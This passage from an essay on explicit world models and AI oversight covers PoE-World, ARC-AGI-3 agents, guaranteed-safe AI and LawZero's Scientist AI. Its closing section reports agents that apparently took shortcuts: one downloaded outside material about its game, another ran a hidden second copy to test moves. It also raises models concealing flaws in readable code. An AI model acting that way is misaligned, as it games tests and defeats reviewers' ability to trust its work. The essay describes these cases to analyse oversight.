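Here p₀(y) is how well a blank pattern would explain the observation, and α sets how readily AXIOM adds patterns. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries to merge patterns in the fourth collection. If it has lost points when the ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, merging those patterns can teach it that the whole bottom edge is dangerous.

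AXIOM and two strong gradient-trained systems, BBF and DreamerV3, played the same ten games for 10,000 steps per game. AXIOM had the highest average reward in six games, tied for the highest in two, and did worse than both other systems in the remaining two. The paper's text describes AXIOM's results as higher or on par in every game, but its table contradicts this. AXIOM's models had between 0.3 million and 1.6 million parameters, while BBF had 6.5 million and DreamerV3 had 420 million.

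People can plot where on the screen AXIOM predicts it will gain or lose points, even though its million numbers are too many to read one by one. People can also correct it. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM classified them as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. The researchers then had it match the recoloured objects to the old types by shape alone, which rescued its performance. They could do this because they knew which part of the model identified objects, but they also knew in advance what would change.

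The games were deliberately made easy to see, with single-colour shapes as objects. People also designed AXIOM's basic assumptions about objects and motion. In games where the networks had done no better than chance after 10,000 steps, they improved with more practice.

### Why explicit systems have fallen behind

Defenders of explicit systems point out that these systems have had far less money and computing power than neural networks. S1 ran on an ordinary desktop computer, so its interviews probably don't show the limit of what AERA could do. But fewer resources explain the gap in performance only if explicit systems would improve with more, as networks have. After four decades of work, Cyc still hasn't given computers the common sense that Lenat wanted.

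Explicit systems also aim to learn from a few examples. In *World Models in Artificial Intelligence*, Del Ser, Lobo and colleagues (2025) argue that AI should build structured knowledge in stages, as Piaget thought children do, and note that young children can infer causes from a few observations. AXIOM's results support this approach. However, Del Ser and colleagues' description of language models as poor at reasoning is out of date, and trained networks can now learn new tasks quickly too.

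One test of this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games in which the player has to work out the controls and the goal without instructions. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, with tools for recording its moves and writing code, completed all 183 public levels. It took 61 per cent fewer actions than the baseline set by people playing each game for the first time. But Opus 5 had already trained on an enormous amount of data, so networks still learn slowly if that training is counted.

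Critics think the main obstacle is that perception and common sense are very hard to write down. This is part of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are hard for computers, and the reverse. A person recognises a cup at once but can't list rules that would pick out every cup. AXIOM is a partial answer, since it learned to find objects without a neural network, but those objects were single-colour shapes, which are rare in real settings such as a kitchen.

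The critics' point is weaker against a system that uses a network for perception and keeps the rest explicit. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that a system can't keep improving itself unless it builds and tests explicit models, such as programs or equations. They accept that a neural network could do this. In their view, networks have made it easy to propose changes, and the hard part now is finding out which ones are right.

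### How PoE-World turns a game into code

WorldCoder, a system from 2024, has a language model write a single Python program that predicts what each action will do. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones. Their system works as follows:

1. It receives a demonstration of a game, less than a minute long. A separate program, the object detector, converts each frame into a list of objects with their positions and speeds.
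2. A language model reads a few frames at a time and writes short programs that would explain what happened. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal speed of −2.
3. The system converts each program into probabilities. The value that the program predicts gets most of the probability, and the others share the rest. A program has no influence on anything it doesn't mention.
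4. A standard optimisation method gives each program a weight, choosing the weights that make the recorded frames most probable.
5. The system deletes programs with very low weights. When the agent has played more, the system repeats the process with the new frames.

To make a prediction, the system multiplies the programs' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight θ:

probability of an outcome ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

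Suppose the player presses left and the possible speeds are −2, 0 and 2. Program A gives −2 a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, while program B gives 0 a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. If both programs have a weight of 1, the speeds −2 and 0 each get 47 per cent. If the recorded frames reduce B's weight to 0.1, −2 gets 78 per cent and 0 gets 12 per cent. A reviewer who read both programs without their weights couldn't tell which one the system relied on more.

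A planner then simulates possible actions in the finished model and chooses among them. The table compares average scores in two Atari games with those of PPO, a widely used method for training networks. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* a player needs to collect a key to score any points.

| System | Practice | Pong | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
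| PPO | 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | Demonstration and up to 3,000 steps | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | Demonstration and up to 3,000 steps | −12.3 | 100 |

PoE-World learned more than the network did from little practice, and it collected the key in a rearranged version of *Montezuma's Revenge* without a new demonstration. But it lost badly at *Pong*, which the network mastered with enough practice.

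The size of the programs matters for oversight. WorldCoder's model of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had fewer than 100 lines, which anyone who knows Python could read quickly, but it wrongly predicted that the player could fly and included bullets that don't exist in the game. PoE-World's model was far more accurate but had over 4,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need more than 20 hours to read it.

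PoE-World also depends on its object detector. The detector was so unreliable that the researchers had to adapt it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games.

In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai and Xiong (2026) worked from images in four control tasks. They found that when a language model writes one program and then repairs it, the program often predicts single steps correctly but contains the wrong law. Their system instead has the language model write a family of programs with adjustable constants, fits the constants to recorded data, and keeps the program that best predicts longer, unseen sequences. When both approaches had only images, this system averaged 87.6 per cent and a neural model averaged 85.8, so using code didn't reduce performance on these tasks.

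### When an agent can ignore its model

PoE-World's planner has to use the model, so changing a rule can change what the agent does. In Tycho, the system that Lehmann and colleagues tested on ARC-AGI-3, the agent is a language model that can write a Python program and either use it to plan or ignore it. The program has four functions, which set up the start of a level, calculate the effect of an action, draw the resulting screen, and determine whether the level has ended. Tycho replays past moves through the program and reports any differences from what really happened.

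In ARC-AGI-3, the score for a completed level depends on the number of actions a typical first-time player needs, h, and the number the agent takes, a:

score = 100 × (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115

Lehmann and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 25 public games in four ways. An agent that takes 40 actions where people need 20 scores 25, and each game's overall score can't exceed 100.

| Who maintains the program | Average score | Approximate cost |
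|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1 | $6,110 |
| The agent that plays | 85.4 | $7,660 |
| A second agent, when the first asks for help | 88.5 | $6,510 |
| A second agent, automatically after a failed test | 83.1 | $9,020 |

With automatic repair, the programs reproduced the games much more accurately, but the agent scored lower than when it decided for itself when to ask for help. Each version was run only once, so the differences between the three versions with a program may be due to chance, but a more accurate program didn't guarantee better play.

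Passing the replay test also doesn't show that a program is right about the future. One game has a hidden limit on the number of moves and shows the remaining moves as a bar of 64 cells. After one move the bar shrinks to 63 cells, which fits any limit from 43 to 127. After the second it shrinks to 61, which narrows the range to 43 to 51. The true limit is 50, but a program with any limit in that range would have passed. A reviewer who saw "45" in the code might take it for a fact the agent had discovered.

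*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that combines code with written notes and estimates of uncertainty. This system raised Opus 4.8's score on these games from 1.5 to 78.4, but much of the improvement may have come from better records and tools rather than from the explicit model. In Tycho, Opus 4.8 scored 79.1 without maintaining a program when it had a well-organised record of its moves and could run code, though the settings differed.

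*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this more directly. All the agents could run code, but some had to describe the game only in words, while others also had to maintain a program. With GPT-5.5, the words-only agents scored higher than those with a basic program, by 58.9 to 51.2 at one level of effort and 72.5 to 69.7 at a higher one. Agents that also had to simplify their program and test it against past moves always scored highest, but used about two to three times as many resources as the words-only agents. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the words-only agents completed every level.

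These experiments used public games, so some models may have seen material about them in training. By late 2026, the newest models had almost no room to improve their scores. When Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with models including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, every version averaged at least 98.68. Having a program mainly affected how many actions the agents took, and the Claude models didn't write one unless something prompted them to.

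Requiring a readable model no longer lowers performance much on games like these, which is good for oversight. But if an agent can win without its model, the model may not be what guides its actions. An overseer could test this by changing a rule in the model and checking whether the agent's choices change. The overseer could also let the agent act only through a planner that uses the model, but this might make the agent worse at other tasks, since Lehmann and colleagues cite research in which forcing agents to simulate their actions reduced performance.

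### Constructability

Constructability, a 2024 proposal, would use language models as programmers and release only the code they write. Many narrow programs would replace one general agent. The models would submit each change as a small edit, which other models and people would review and test. People would check the whole program before release, and it wouldn't learn afterwards.

Overseers would read the code, the tests and the history of changes. They still couldn't see inside the language model that wrote the code or any small networks the code used for perception.

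The most serious objection is that ordinary code can't do what networks do. Supporters point to Stockfish, a chess program that was better than any human before it adopted a neural network in 2020. It had improved greatly for years while its code stayed about the same length. But chess has exact rules, and perception is much harder, as the proposal's own prototype shows. The prototype recognised a kind of flower by combining small networks for parts such as petals. It was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for one small network trained on the whole task.

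### Guaranteed-safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a stricter approach called guaranteed-safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. An AI system may propose any plan, but the plan goes ahead only if the verifier can prove that it meets the specification in the model. For example, the specification might require the chance of a robot injuring someone to stay below one in a million.

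People would read the world model and the specification, and a program could check the proof. The system that proposes plans could stay completely opaque. Any network that helped write the model or that converts camera images into the model's terms could also stay opaque, but an error by either kind of network could make the proof worthless.

The main objection, as with the Gödel machine's axioms, is that an accurate model of the world is hard to build, even when that world is an old video game. On random frames from *Montezuma's Revenge*, PoE-World correctly predicted the complete next state of the objects only 31 per cent of the time.

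Defenders reply that a model can be safe without being accurate, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. For example, a robot's designers don't need to predict where a person will walk. They can assume that people might move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and have the verifier prove that the robot would always stop in time. This is a good answer for a warehouse, but the proof wouldn't cover someone running at 5 metres per second. If the designers allow for that and every other rare event, the verifier may approve almost no useful actions.

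### The Scientist AI

Bengio's organisation LawZero is working on a system that would understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes its two main parts. The estimator, a neural network, gives the probability that a statement is true. The generator proposes explanations in the form of causal claims, which the estimator judges. The finished system could act as a guardrail for AI agents, for example by estimating whether a planned action would cause harm.

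LawZero's researchers would change the training data to separate facts from opinions. The estimator would learn that a certain person wrote "the Earth is flat", not that the Earth is flat. No matter how many people repeated the claim, the estimator would learn only about those people.

They also want training to ignore the effects of a prediction. Suppose a forecaster earns rewards for being right and predicts that a bank will fail. Customers might withdraw their money because of the forecast and make it come true, which would teach the forecaster to influence events. To avoid this, the researchers would ask hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the forecaster had announced a 5 per cent chance. They say that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

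People could read the causal claims but couldn't see inside the estimator, whose estimates everything else depends on, so a sceptic could object that it might develop hidden preferences during training. Fornasiere and colleagues reply that the estimator starts as a random network without goals and never gets feedback that rewards having them. They add that its predictions would have to pass through the stated causal claims, which they expect would make goals harder to hide.

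This last safeguard works only if the claims determine the probabilities. The estimator could rate a drug unsafe for one reason while the generator gave a different, plausible explanation. Changing a claim and checking whether the probability changes would help detect this. LawZero is still building the system and plans to test each part at increasing scale.

### The opaque author

In all of these designs, a reader has to consider who or what wrote the readable part. A reviewer could often find a language model's innocent mistake, but a model could make something it deliberately concealed look harmless. Programmers did this in the Underhanded C Contest, which invited them to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaved. In many entries, the flaw was hard to spot even for readers who knew that something was wrong.

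Language models have already taken shortcuts that no one would have found by reading the code they wrote to model a game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early test in which an agent seems to have discovered which game it was playing and downloaded outside material about it. Another agent appears to have started a second copy of its game to try out moves without using up actions. Rodionov closed these loopholes and discarded the results.

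Notes can make a language model's work easier to check. OPINE-World records the observations behind each hypothesis and the explanations it has abandoned. In a test on five games, Courtis and colleagues found that the system needed fewer actions and less rewriting per level with these notes than without them. The notes could give a reviewer the kind of reasons MYCIN's rules lacked, but the reviewer would still have to check them against the recorded observations, because the language model writes the notes about its own work.

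Some of the difficulty of oversight also moves to the networks that the code calls. *Code World Model* (2026) describes a design in which readable code keeps track of a virtual world, while a neural video model produces what the user sees. A reviewer could confirm in the code that a door is closed, but the video might show it open. In a robot, a network would instead supply information to the code, so a rule such as "stop if a person is ahead" would be only as reliable as the network that detects people. That network has a much narrower job than one that controls the whole robot, so it is easier to test.

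The main advantage of having a network write code is that people can remove the network afterwards. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), WorldCoder's finished model runs without calling a language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) makes a similar point about separating the network that writes a model from the code that runs it. Once the network is removed, reviewers can freeze the code. A self-programming system that keeps learning loses this advantage because it still needs the network to write new code.
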